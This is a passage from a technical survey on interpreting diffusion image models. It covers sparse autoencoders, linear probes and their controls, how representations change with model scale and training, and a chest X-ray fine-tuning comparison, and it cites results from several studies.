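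The most basic objection is that SAE features may not reflect anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and obtained features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. If that carries over to images, an SAE could find a "blue" feature in an untrained denoiser simply because the input contains blue pixels. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scores might reflect simple properties such as colour, and left the question to later work. The objection applies more to feature names and similarity scores than to steering, because an untrained denoiser produces no pictures to steer. A knitting feature that adds wool to a picture relies on something the denoiser learned.

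### Choosing the concepts in advance

One reply to the trouble with naming is to fix the names before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, start from a list of concepts such as "blond hair", "blue eyes" and "on horseback". Each concept gets its own block of ten coefficients. For any prompt, the blocks of absent concepts are zero, and the blocks of present ones contain learned values that are the same in every prompt. There is no encoder, and training adjusts the decoder and the blocks together to minimise

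$$L=\lVert X-W\,\sigma(Y)\rVert$$

where the columns of $X$ are the vectors to reconstruct, $Y$ contains the blocks, $W$ is the decoder and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The list of concepts determines which coefficients are zero, so the method needs no sparsity penalty.

They applied it to about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, leaving some combinations out of training. Blond hair and blue eyes, for example, never appeared together in certain scenes. To change brown hair to blond, they set the first block to zero, filled in the second and decoded the result. They inspected more than 50 pictures, and the hair colour was correct in all of them, including those with combinations absent from training. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

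The vectors in this experiment are text embeddings, so swapping two hair colours is close to rewriting the prompt and reveals little about how the denoiser represents hair. El Harzli and colleagues expect the method to work on a denoiser's activations too, but have not yet tried it. Even there, it could find only the concepts on its list, so it would lose the main attraction of an ordinary SAE, which is finding features that nobody thought to look for. The method's features can also still mix concepts that always occur together in the training prompts, like the glasses direction that also contained age.

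## Linear probes: what can be read from the activations

Linear probes, like supervised sparse autoencoders, start from a list of named concepts. They predict labels such as "dog" from the activations but don't reconstruct the activations.

### Fitting a probe

To probe a denoiser for object classes, a researcher compresses a labelled photograph, adds noise at a chosen level and runs the network once. The prompt has to be empty or generic, because naming the object would put the answer into the activations. The chosen layer produces a vector $h_n$ at each of $N$ image locations. The researcher averages these vectors and fits a classifier to the average:

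$$\bar h=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N h_n,\qquad \hat y=\text{softmax}(W\bar h+b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every location, the probe skips the averaging and applies the same $W$ to each $h_n$.

The probe must be weak because a strong one could do the recognising itself. A deep network can find a dog in raw pixels, so its success on a layer's activations would reveal little about that layer. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, show how much the choice of probe can matter. Their models generate driving routes by denoising, and they used probes to choose the best of 16 routes from the starting noise alone. In one setting, random picks had an average error of 3.76 metres. A linear probe's picks were no better, at 3.79, but a nonlinear network's picks averaged 3.26.

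With 1,280 numbers per vector, even a linear probe has enough weights to match arbitrary labels on a small set of examples. In *Geometry Without Coordinates*, Doğan, Leuze and Schöttl (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn laser scans of streets into depth maps and segmentations. To check how much of a probe's score came from fitting arbitrary patterns, they replaced the model's activations with random vectors that had the same mean and spread in each coordinate. Probes on the random vectors reached a mean IoU of about 0.08, compared with 0.36 to 0.65 for real activations.

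However, Doğan and colleagues trained and tested those probes on the same sample. On separate scenes, the best real activations scored 0.231 and the random vectors scored 0.035 to 0.038. The ratio is still about six to one, but 0.231 is the better estimate of what a linear probe can read from this model.

Random vectors are an easy control to beat because they contain nothing about the image. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), an early probing study of Stable Diffusion, used a harder control by fitting the same probes to a copy of the network with random weights. This shows what the architecture and the input provide before the network is trained. A third option is to probe the network's input, as *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) did for a model that denoises the features of DINOv2,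 a pretrained vision network, instead of pixels.

| Control | Task and score | Trained denoiser | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | street-scene classes, mean IoU | 0.231 | 0.035–0.038 |
| Same network, random weights | main object's outline, Dice | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| The denoiser's noisy input | ImageNet class, accuracy | 81.1% | 80.5% |

The 81% accuracy in the last row is misleading, because the denoiser added almost nothing to what DINOv2 had already made readable.

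### Objects, depth and actions

Chen and colleagues asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the layout of a scene before the picture is visible. They generated pictures in 15 steps, then used other networks to outline the main object and estimate the depth of every pixel in the finished pictures. After removing unsuitable pictures, they trained the probes on 246 and tested them on the other 371. Each probe used the activations from one self-attention layer at one step.

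The score for outlines is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. A Dice of 0.85 for one picture corresponds to an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.74. The probes reached an average Dice of 0.84 by step 5 and 0.85 at the end. Their depth error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 over the same steps, compared with 0.95 for the random-weight network. An ordinary depth estimator failed on the partly denoised pictures until step 11, but it was built for clean pictures, while the probes were fitted to activations from each noise level. A fairer comparison is with probes on a layer of the image autoencoder that received the same noisy grid. Those probes reached a Dice of only 0.15 at step 5, so the denoiser had made the layout much easier to read.

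More recent studies test harder distinctions. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, trained transformers of 458 million and 675 million parameters to generate ImageNet pictures. In each model, an encoder builds features from the noisy image, and a separate decoder uses them to predict the velocity. Linear probes on the encoders classified images into 1,000 classes with 59.6% and 61.8% accuracy, where chance is 0.1%. Both models had received class labels as prompts during training, which may have helped to separate the classes even though the labels were left out during probing. Linear probes for segmentation reached a mean IoU of 50.5 and 53.8 (out of 100) on photographs from VOC2012, and 25.8 and 27.9 on the more crowded scenes of ADE20K.

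The activations of Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, distinguish actions as similar as pouring something and pretending to pour it. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran et al., 2026) used them to classify videos into 174 such actions with 72.6% accuracy. Under the same protocol, an older video diffusion model had reached 59.7%, and V-JEPA, a network trained for video understanding, 72.2%. The classifier was not a linear probe, since it also learned which locations and frames to attend to. For depth, the study used a readout network with 23 million parameters and got a relative error of 0.075, compared with 0.084 for an earlier frozen video network. These results show that the activations contain information about actions and depth, but not how much computation the readouts needed to extract it.

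### Why accuracy drops in the last layers

Probe accuracy usually peaks somewhere inside the network and at a moderate noise level, though the exact position varies widely.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Best layer | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformer, 458M | linear probe, object class | encoder block 15 of 20 | 15% |
| ImageNet transformer, 675M | linear probe, object class | encoder block 17 of 22 | 15% |
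| Veo 3 | linear probe, action | about 70% of depth | about 60% |
| Veo 3 | attention probe, action | about 80% of depth | about 30% |
| Wan 2.2, an open video model | agreement with caption embeddings | about 25% of depth | 60% |

The score for Wan 2.2 requires no trained probe. It measures whether videos that are close neighbours in the denoiser's activations also have captions that are close neighbours in a language model's embeddings.

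Early layers do poorly because they have combined little information from different parts of the image. The decline in late layers is related to what the network must output. A transformer keeps one vector per patch, and each block adds to it. If the network must predict the velocity $v=\epsilon-x$, this vector has to preserve the exact noise in its patch until the end, although the noise is unrelated to the object's class.

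Liang and colleagues tested this with transformers that work on 16 × 16 pixel patches, or 768 numbers each. Eight directions explain 90% of the variance in clean patches, while it takes 668 to explain the same share for the velocity. At 50% noise, a probe near the end of the network reached 27.5% accuracy on ImageNet when the model predicted the clean image and 4.6% when it predicted the velocity. The velocity model also failed to generate good images, with an FID of 140 compared with 10 for the clean-image model, so it may have learned little overall. Giving a velocity model a wider running state raised probe accuracy to 27.8%. This fits the explanation, but widening the state also makes velocity models generate properly, so the two effects are hard to separate.

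Ji and colleagues' models give cleaner evidence because they all generate reasonable pictures. In the smaller standard model, probe accuracy fell by 7.8 points between the best block and the encoder's output. They then removed the connections that carry each block's input past it and instead summed the outputs of all blocks at the end. The drop shrank to 1.2 points, and the FID improved from 8.98 to 7.68. Apparently, the class stayed easier to read because the blocks no longer had to pass on every detail. The new model also had a different initialisation and fewer encoder blocks, but a standard encoder with the same number of blocks as the new one did worse on both measures.

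### A theory of the noise peak

The peak in noise is more surprising, since a clean image contains all the information that a noisy one does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain it with a simple model of images. Each of $K$ classes has its own small set of directions, at right angles to those of every other class. An image from class $k$ is

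$$x_0=U_k a+\delta\,\tilde U_k e$$

where $U_k$ contains the directions of class $k$, $\tilde U_k$ contains those of all the other classes, and $a$ and $e$ are standard random numbers. The first term represents what defines the class. The second represents incidental detail such as the background, and is weaker when $\delta$ is below 1. All classes are equally common and have equally many directions. The noisy image is $x_0+\sigma\epsilon$.

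For such images, the best possible denoiser has an exact formula. It weights each class by its probability given the noisy image, then shrinks the image's coordinates. When the class is certain, it multiplies coordinates along the class's directions by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ and all others by $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\delta=0.2$, these factors are 0.96 and 0.50 at low noise ($\sigma=0.2$), and 0.50 and 0.04 at $\sigma=1$. More noise therefore removes detail much faster than it removes the class, which should make the class easier to read.

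Too much noise makes the class itself uncertain. Li, Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of a representation as the energy along the true class's directions divided by the remaining energy, and derive the approximation

$$\text{SNR}\approx\frac{C_t}{K-1}\left(\frac{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}h(w^+)}{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}h(w^-)}\right)^2,\qquad h(w)=(1-\delta^2)w+\delta^2$$

Here $w^+$ is the average probability given to the true class, $w^-$ is the average for each wrong class, and $C_t$ falls slowly as noise increases. The next table uses three classes, $\delta=0.2$ and probabilities chosen for illustration.

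| Noise $\sigma$ | True class $w^+$ | Each wrong class $w^-$ | Squared bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.7 |

The ratio rises while noise removes detail and falls once the classes become hard to tell apart.

Probe accuracy and the measured ratio rose and fell together in experiments on artificial data with three classes, and in pretrained diffusion models tested on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs. The peak remained on artificial data when the researchers relaxed the assumptions about right angles and equal classes. It faded in models trained on so few pictures that they memorised them, and accuracy in those models only declined as noise increased.

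The curves agree in shape. For real models, the researchers computed the ratio from the network's own activations, so the theory did not predict in advance where the peak would be. The theory also doesn't cover layers. It concerns properties that define a class, so a probe for fine texture could well do best with less noise. The depth probes on Stable Diffusion kept improving slightly up to the last, cleanest step. The best noise level also depends on the type of probe. On Veo 3, the attention probe peaked at half the noise level of the linear probe. King and colleagues suggest that at low noise the relevant information is scattered over particular patches, so simple averaging dilutes it.

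This complicates comparisons between training runs, including those that use probe accuracy to measure the effect of compute or track how accuracy changes over training. If probe accuracy peaks at different layers or noise levels in two denoisers, probing both at one fixed layer and noise level can give a higher score to the one with the lower peak.

### Readable information may be unused

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the patches that contained objects, yet changing those patches did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the same patches did affect the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar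 in a language model by breaking its activations into SAE features. For many of the features that a probe relied on, editing the feature changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

The direction that best predicts a property can be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h_1=y+n$ and $h_2=0.1n$, where $y$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated variation of the same size. The combination $h_1-10h_2$ equals $y$ exactly, so a perfect probe has weights $(1,-10)$. But changing $y$ changes only $h_1$, while an edit along the probe's weights would mostly change $h_2$.

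Ridge regression penalises large weights. If $y$ and $n$ both have variance 1, a penalty of 1 changes the weights to about $(0.33,-0.03)$, which is almost exactly the direction in which $y$ acts. However, this probe is less accurate, explaining only 45% of the variance in $y$. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports this pattern in a small transformer. Probes without a penalty predicted their target but failed when used for edits, whereas ridge probes selected by their effect under intervention mostly worked.

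High probe accuracy does not show that individual directions correspond to human concepts. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes all class scores by the same amount and leaves the predictions unchanged, so the row for "dog" is not a unique "dog direction". Rotating the activation space changes what each coordinate means, but the best achievable accuracy stays the same because $W$ can rotate with it. A linear probe can also read classes that don't form compact clusters. When Ji and colleagues classified each image by its nearest neighbours in activation space, the smaller standard model reached 31.1% accuracy at 10% noise, about half of its best linear-probe accuracy.

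A linear probe can be useful even if the network doesn't use the information it reads. Zhang and colleagues used one to choose among 16 routes after the first denoising pass, then completed only the chosen route. In the planner from the earlier example, this reduced the average error from 3.76 to 3.09 metres and took 25 network runs instead of 160.

### Editing through a probe

To find out whether Stable Diffusion uses its representation of layout, Chen and colleagues edited the activations through their probes. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, giving a new outline $m'$. Then they changed the activations until the frozen probe predicted $m'$, following the gradient

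$$g=\frac{\partial L(\text{probe}(h),m')}{\partial h}$$

where $L$ is the probe's training loss. With two classes, this gradient lies along one direction at every location, the difference between the rows of $W$ for "object" and "background". The optimiser they used rescales each coordinate separately, so the edits followed that direction only approximately.

They edited self-attention layers in the upsampling half of the U-Net during the first five steps, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 edits, the object in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median Dice of 0.69. The object in the original picture scored 0.46 against the shifted outline, because the two outlines overlap. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map and edited all self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error relative to the requested map fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

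These results are much stronger evidence than the probe scores that the model uses its layout representation, but they compare edited pictures only with unedited ones. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of vision transformers, uses a stricter control. It removes a probe's direction from every activation, using the same kind of projection that took age out of the glasses direction. It then does the same with ten random directions to check that the damage is specific to the probe's direction. A random edit would be unlikely to move an object to a requested place in Stable Diffusion, but the same control would show how much of the change depends on the probe's exact direction.

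Within the same model, a probe can read information from the activations at a stage when editing them gives little control over the image. The probes outlined objects most accurately at the end of generation, but edits late in the process could not effectively move the objects.

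## How model size, data and training compute change the representations

Linear probes are also the main tool for studying scale, because researchers can run the same probe on a whole family of models and compare the scores. Public models are rarely suited to this comparison. Stable Diffusion XL, for example, is larger than Stable Diffusion 2 but also has a second text encoder, so a difference between their scores may have little to do with size. For the *Abra* study, Chickering and colleagues therefore trained six diffusion transformers with the same dataset, text encoder and type of architecture, and probed each one at many points in its training.

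### Dividing compute between model and data

The six models have between 60 million and 2 billion parameters and were trained with roughly $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs. They generate 512 × 512 pixel images. Their text encoder is Qwen3-4B, a language model whose weights stayed fixed, so any improvement in the representations came from the denoiser.

The main aim was to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. A larger model costs more per picture, so it can train on fewer pictures. If $T$ is the number of image tokens per parameter, then $D=TN$, and the usual rule $C=6ND$ becomes

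$$C=6TN^2,\qquad N=\sqrt{\frac{C}{6T}}$$

A model with 2 billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter trains on $4\times10^{11}$ image tokens, or about 390 million pictures at 1,024 tokens each. Training takes about $6\times(2\times10^9)\times(4\times10^{11})=4.8\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. The same compute could train a model with 4 billion parameters on half as many pictures, at 50 tokens per parameter.

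Chickering and colleagues trained every model to 400 tokens per parameter. They kept the learning rate constant, so they could treat each checkpoint along the way as the end of a shorter run. For each ratio $T$ they fitted a curve across the model sizes,

$$L(C;T)=A_T\,C^{-\alpha_T}+\beta_T$$

and then looked for the ratio with the lowest loss at a given compute. The answer was about 200, ten times the usual figure of 20 text tokens per parameter for language models. Most of the other fitting methods they tried gave between 183 and 202.

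With compute held fixed, training on too much data raised the loss far less than training on too little. At 400 tokens per parameter, the loss was less than 0.5% above the best achievable at that compute. The loss also falls slowly as compute increases. In one fit the exponent is 0.014, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about $10^{-0.014}\approx0.97$, a 3% reduction. This small change in loss gives little indication of how much the activations change.

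The best ratio depends on the metric. FID compares generated and real images using features from Inception, an image classifier. Several other metrics make the same kind of comparison with a different formula or different features.

| Measure | Network that supplies the features | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 |
| FID | Inception | 182 |
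| Loss | none | about 200 |
| KID | Inception | 257 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 |

Larger models trained on less data do better on the two scores that use DINOv2, the pretrained vision network from the probing experiments. But scores near both ends of the table use CLIP features, so the choice of features doesn't explain the whole spread. For some scores, the best ratio also changes with compute. For FID, it grows roughly as $C^{0.12}$, or by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute.

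The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on picture resolution. In a separate experiment with models of up to 500 million parameters, it rose from about 165 tokens per parameter for 256-pixel pictures to 247 for 768-pixel ones. But the number of pictures per parameter fell from about 0.64 to 0.11, because a small picture contains 256 tokens and a large one 2,304.

### Probe accuracy favours larger models

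For the ImageNet probes, Chickering and colleagues tried different layers and noise levels and kept the best accuracy for each checkpoint, so a change in which layer or noise level works best does not distort the comparison. The loss at each noise level also follows its own scaling curve, and it stops improving earlier at some noise levels than at others.

Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and at a noise level of about 70%, compared with 15% for the ImageNet transformers of Ji and colleagues. This may be partly because the *Abra* models were trained mostly on very noisy pictures, with a median noise level of about 87%.

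At any fixed number of tokens per parameter, the best probe accuracy followed a smooth scaling law in compute. Over the range tested, the best ratio for accuracy was much lower than 200 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, then, a larger model trained on fewer images gets a higher probe score. This doesn't imply that training a model past that ratio makes its activations worse.

However, the best number of tokens per parameter for probe accuracy rises with compute, while the best number for loss stays near 200. Chickering and colleagues estimate that the two meet at a model of about 6 billion parameters and $5\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. These figures are consistent, since 6 billion parameters at 200 tokens each require $1.2\times10^{12}$ tokens, which makes $6ND$ equal to $4.3\times10^{22}$. But the estimate extrapolates to three times the size of the largest *Abra* model, and to about ten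 times the compute that model needs at 200 tokens per parameter.

Beyond the meeting point, the trend implies that a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter would have too little data for the best probe accuracy. Chickering and colleagues write the opposite, that such models "will no longer be undertrained for understanding", which appears to be a mistake.

One reason to be careful about the preference for larger models is that their activations are wider. The width grows from 384 numbers per token in the smallest model to 1,792 in the largest, so a linear probe for 1,000 classes has about 384,000 weights for the smallest model and 1.8 million for the largest. The extra weights could raise accuracy even if the activations were no better organised, and this alone would push the optimum towards larger models. Probing an untrained copy of each model would show how large this effect is.

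The other problem is batch size, which doubled with model size. At equal compute, the larger model trained on less data also had the larger batch. Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids both problems, because its width and batch size never change. The model with 1 billion parameters was trained with a batch size of 2,048, which Dombrowski and colleagues credited for Stable Diffusion's interpretability. Probe accuracy scaled smoothly, with no sign of a jump at that batch size, although their claim was about attention maps.

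### Scaling with a constant batch size

Representations also improve with scale when the batch size stays the same. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) studied SiT, a family of transformers that generate ImageNet pictures from class labels, with a batch size of 256 throughout. The paper measured how closely SiT's activations agree with DINOv2's. Its score, CKNNA, is high when the same pictures are close neighbours in both networks' activations.

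Agreement increased with model size and training time, but slowly. Even after 7 million steps, the score was still below the score between DINOv2 and MoCov3, another vision network trained without labels. At this batch size, 7 million steps amount to 1.8 billion images, counting repeats, or about 1,400 passes through ImageNet. More compute of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap soon.

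Depth estimation shows a similar trend. In *Scaling Properties of Diffusion Models for Perceptual Tasks*, Ravishankar, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained six class-conditional transformers with between 14.8 million and 1.9 billion parameters, all for 400,000 steps with a batch size of 256. They then fine-tuned each for 30,000 steps to estimate depth from a photograph, and found the error fell as a power law in compute.

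This is weaker evidence about representations than a probe would give, because fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights and a larger model might simply be better at learning the new task. Another of their experiments therefore held model size at 458 million parameters and changed only the length of pretraining, from 60,000 to 120,000 steps. After identical fine-tuning, the models with more pretraining estimated depth more accurately, so something learned from generating pictures evidently helped with depth. Because the experiment covers only a doubling of pretraining, it cannot show how long the improvement continues.

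The comparison that comes closest to the idea of an interpretable latent space is in an appendix to *Bigger is not Always Better*, by Mei, Tu and colleagues (2024). They trained text-to-image U-Nets with the design of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at sizes from 39 million to 5 billion parameters. Every model trained for 500,000 steps with a batch of 2,048, or about a billion pictures. To test interpretability, they mixed the CLIP embeddings of two prompts,

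$$c_\alpha=\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B$$

and generated pictures for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Between an old computer and a fancy mobile phone, the 2-billion-parameter model drew a tablet computer with a touch pen. Mei and colleagues judged that larger models gave more coherent and plausible pictures along the way.

This comparison is based on looking at example pictures, with no score and no raters. It also concerns the text embedding, which is a different latent space from the layer activations used in probing. A given mixture of the two prompts is the same point in the text-embedding space for every model, so the comparison shows how each denoiser responds to an embedding that no ordinary prompt would produce. Schaerf's halfway mixture produced the interior of a room, which shows that this response can be poor.

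Still, the comparison suggests that a batch size of 2,048 is not enough to organise a model's response to text. Mei and colleagues judged that the small U-Nets interpolated less well than the large ones, even though they had seen the same number of pictures. Model size and compute rose together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Better representations from the same amount of training

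Compute is not the only way to improve a denoiser's activations. Yu and colleagues went on to train for agreement with DINOv2 directly, with a method they call representation alignment, or REPA. DINOv2 receives the clean picture and produces a vector $y_n$ for each patch. The denoiser receives the noisy picture, and a small extra network $g$ converts its activation $h_n$ at an early layer into a prediction of $y_n$. The training loss becomes

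$$L=L_{\text{velocity}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{sim}\big(y_n,\,g(h_n)\big)\right]$$

where sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine. With $\lambda=0.5$, 675 million parameters and 400,000 steps, REPA lowered the FID from 17.2 to 7.9. Ordinary training of the same model reached only 8.3 after 7 million steps. Probe accuracy was also higher than without REPA after the same number of steps.

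The saving is large, but part of it comes from knowledge that DINOv2 had already learned in its own training. Aligning a diffusion model with 458 million parameters to the vision network MAE gave a probe accuracy of 57.3% and an FID of 12.5, while aligning it to the large version of DINOv2 gave 68.1% and 10.0. The diffusion model, its data and the number of steps were the same, so the extra accuracy must come from the network being imitated.

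Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training*, look for the obstacle in ordinary training instead. They start from the premise that even a perfect network makes errors, because part of the training target, such as the exact noise in a nearly clean picture, is impossible to predict. These errors average to zero over many pictures, but each one still pushes the weights in a random direction. All noise levels share the same weights, so randomness at one level disturbs the activations at the others.

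The remedy is to give less weight to noise levels with more unpredictable targets. In a simplified model with a single output, Yao and colleagues show that the weights' random variation is lowest when

$$w(\lambda)\times\text{Var}(\text{target}\mid\text{noisy input})=\text{constant}$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the noise level and $w$ for its weight in the loss. If the unpredictable variance is 0.1 at one level and 0.4 at another, the first should get four times the weight. Their practical method uses a formula that is easier to compute than this variance.

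It lowered the FID of the 675-million-parameter model from 17.2 to 15.0 at 400,000 steps, without any outside network. At 130 million parameters, FID fell only from 33.0 to 32.3. Probes on a model from a longer run (800 passes through the data) beat those on ordinary SiT (1,400 passes) at all three noise levels tested, but REPA's were better still. The theory also suggests that batch size could matter, because averaging over more examples would shrink the same random pushes. A lower learning rate could have a similar effect.

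Changing the architecture can also improve the representations. Diffusion transformers usually lack the long skip connections of a U-Net. *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this affects their activations. The researchers trained two transformers on ImageNet with the same settings, including a batch size of 256, but added connections from the first half of the layers to the second in only one of them.

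Researchers used the activations for several tasks. The first in the table is finding the same point in two photographs, such as the left ear of two different dogs, without further training. For the segmentation tasks, they trained only a small readout, while for the depth task they also fine-tuned the denoiser.

| Model | Steps | FID | Matching points | Horse segmentation, mIoU | Street segmentation, mIoU | Depth accuracy |
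|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without long skips | 400,000 | 20.87 | 34.68 | 30.35 | 50.22 | 0.70 |
| With long skips | 100,000 | 21.67 | 38.85 | 35.24 | 50.70 | 0.73 |
| With long skips | 400,000 | 14.39 | 41.10 | 36.32 | 51.55 | 0.74 |

At 400,000 steps, the skip connections improved every score. The middle row is the most useful because it compares models that generate pictures of similar quality. The model with skips had better activations for every task in the table, though it had trained for a quarter as many steps. Its advantage disappeared in only one test, a version of the matching task in which Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. In that test, the model with skips scored 64.43 after 100,000 steps, slightly below the 64.70 of the model without them.

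Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to long skips carrying noise past the middle layers. The network needs the noise for its final prediction, but in the middle layers it would mix with information about the picture. This explanation fits Ji and colleagues' finding that classes stay easier to read when a network's blocks don't have to pass on every detail. It also suggests that the skip connections around a U-Net's h-space may keep the information there cleaner.

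In these experiments, picture quality and the quality of the activations mostly improved together. *Representation by Design in Generation*, by Wu, Wang and Wei (2026), separates the two more clearly. They add an extra "class token" to the image tokens and make two noisy versions of each training picture. The network is trained to use the class token from one version to predict the class token that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the other. Because the two versions have different noise, the prediction can only succeed if the class token represents the picture they share.

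The baseline used the same extra token and pairs of noisy pictures, but not this training objective. After a million steps, linear probes on the ordinary image tokens were 70.1% accurate with the objective and 60.0% without it. Segmentation with frozen activations also improved, from an mIoU of 57.2 to 60.8, but picture quality, measured by FID, was slightly worse, at 5.26 compared with 5.12. In a text-to-image model trained on a million captioned pictures, the same objective improved the FID slightly, from 2.52 to 2.37.

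### Whether better probe scores mean better interpretability

Probe accuracy can rise even as the generated images get worse. Yu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model for 400,000 steps with REPA applied at different depths, and each time fitted a probe to the layer they had aligned with DINOv2.

| Layer aligned with DINOv2 | Probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.2% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 10.0 |
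| 12 | 69.4% | 11.2 |
| 16 | 71.1% | 12.1 |

They suggest that aligning an early layer leaves the later ones free to work on fine detail. From layer 8 onwards, a probe can identify the classes more accurately, but the model gets worse at generating pictures. The last row has the highest probe score but not the best pictures, so a higher score does not always mean that the denoiser has a more useful understanding of the picture.

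A high probe score also doesn't show that individual directions correspond to human concepts. Scaling could raise the score without making the parts of an activation easier to interpret.

The best evidence on whether scale makes individual units easier to interpret comes from image classifiers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict what activates 84 units from each of nine models (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). In most of the models, a unit was a single channel of a layer. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activate it strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They then saw one new picture of each kind and had to choose the one that activates the unit more.

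When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by guessing. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters and was almost a decade old, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no more interpretable. With synthetic examples, designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible, interpretability may even have declined as accuracy rose.

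More data did not make units easier to interpret overall either. The study included two architectures, each trained once on about a million ImageNet pictures and once on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. In the models trained on web data, units in later layers were easier to interpret than those in early layers, so the additional data may have changed where the interpretable units are.

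The 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because participants chose between the most extreme pictures in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with pictures from the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply. Participants had apparently learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but much less about its ordinary behaviour.

This result is a reason not to treat rising probe accuracy as a sign of growing interpretability, but it doesn't settle whether diffusion models become more interpretable with scale. The classifiers were small by current standards, and the largest had fewer parameters than all but the smallest *Abra* model. More importantly, the test covered only single units. One reason to expect improvement with scale was that a larger network could have a separate unit for each concept. Zimmermann and colleagues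 found no sign of this, but a network that represents concepts as directions across many units could become more orderly without any single unit becoming clearer. In SDXL Turbo, SAE features corresponded to more consistent pictures than single neurons did.

A limited search found no study comparing SAE features or editing directions across diffusion models that differ only in size, which would be needed to isolate the effect of model size. *TIDE* (2025) trains SAEs on a diffusion transformer and reports scaling laws, but for the size of the SAE. Reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew from 4,608 to 73,728 features and as more features could be active at once. *Revelio* (2024) trains SAEs on different layers, noise levels and architectures, but not on models that differ only in size.

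The *Abra* family would suit the experiment, but the different activation widths of its models would again complicate the comparison. With eight features for every number in an activation, the dictionary would have 3,072 features for the smallest model and 14,336 for the largest, so the larger model might appear to represent more concepts simply because its dictionary had more entries. If both dictionaries had the same number of features, the larger model would have fewer features per dimension and perhaps a worse reconstruction. A difference that appeared under both choices would be more convincing, especially if it also appeared when the features were tested by people or through edits.

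## Fine-tuning on chest X-rays with a frozen or a trained text encoder

Two fine-tuning runs are easier to compare than two models of different sizes, because they can start from the same weights and use the same images. Dombrowski and colleagues compared two such runs on chest X-rays. In both runs, they trained the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2 and froze its image autoencoder, but they trained the text encoder in only one.

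### Localisation with each encoder

The training set had 162,651 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Each came with its "impression", the summary in the radiologist's report. Both runs used a batch size of 256. The run with the trained encoder lasted 60,000 steps, following the recipe from *RoentGen*. The run with the frozen encoder lasted 30,000 steps, because those models did better then than after longer training. Counting repeats, the first run processed 15.4 million images and the second 7.7 million.

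The test images came from MS-CXR, in which radiologists have drawn boxes around signs of disease and matched each box to a phrase. Dombrowski and colleagues used the attention map for the disease word, or the average of the maps for all the words if the phrase did not name the disease. They repeated the training several times and averaged the scores.

| Disease | Test cases | AUC-ROC, trained encoder | AUC-ROC, frozen encoder | CNR, trained encoder | CNR, frozen encoder |
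|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 61 | 45 | 86 | −0.15 | 1.25 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 333 | 45 | 73 | −0.16 | 0.67 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 117 | 53 | 86 | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 46 | 54 | 89 | 0.09 | 1.36 |
| Lung opacity | 82 | 53 | 83 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 96 | 40 | 83 | −0.27 | 1.05 |
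| Pneumonia | 182 | 49 | 85 | −0.05 | 1.16 |
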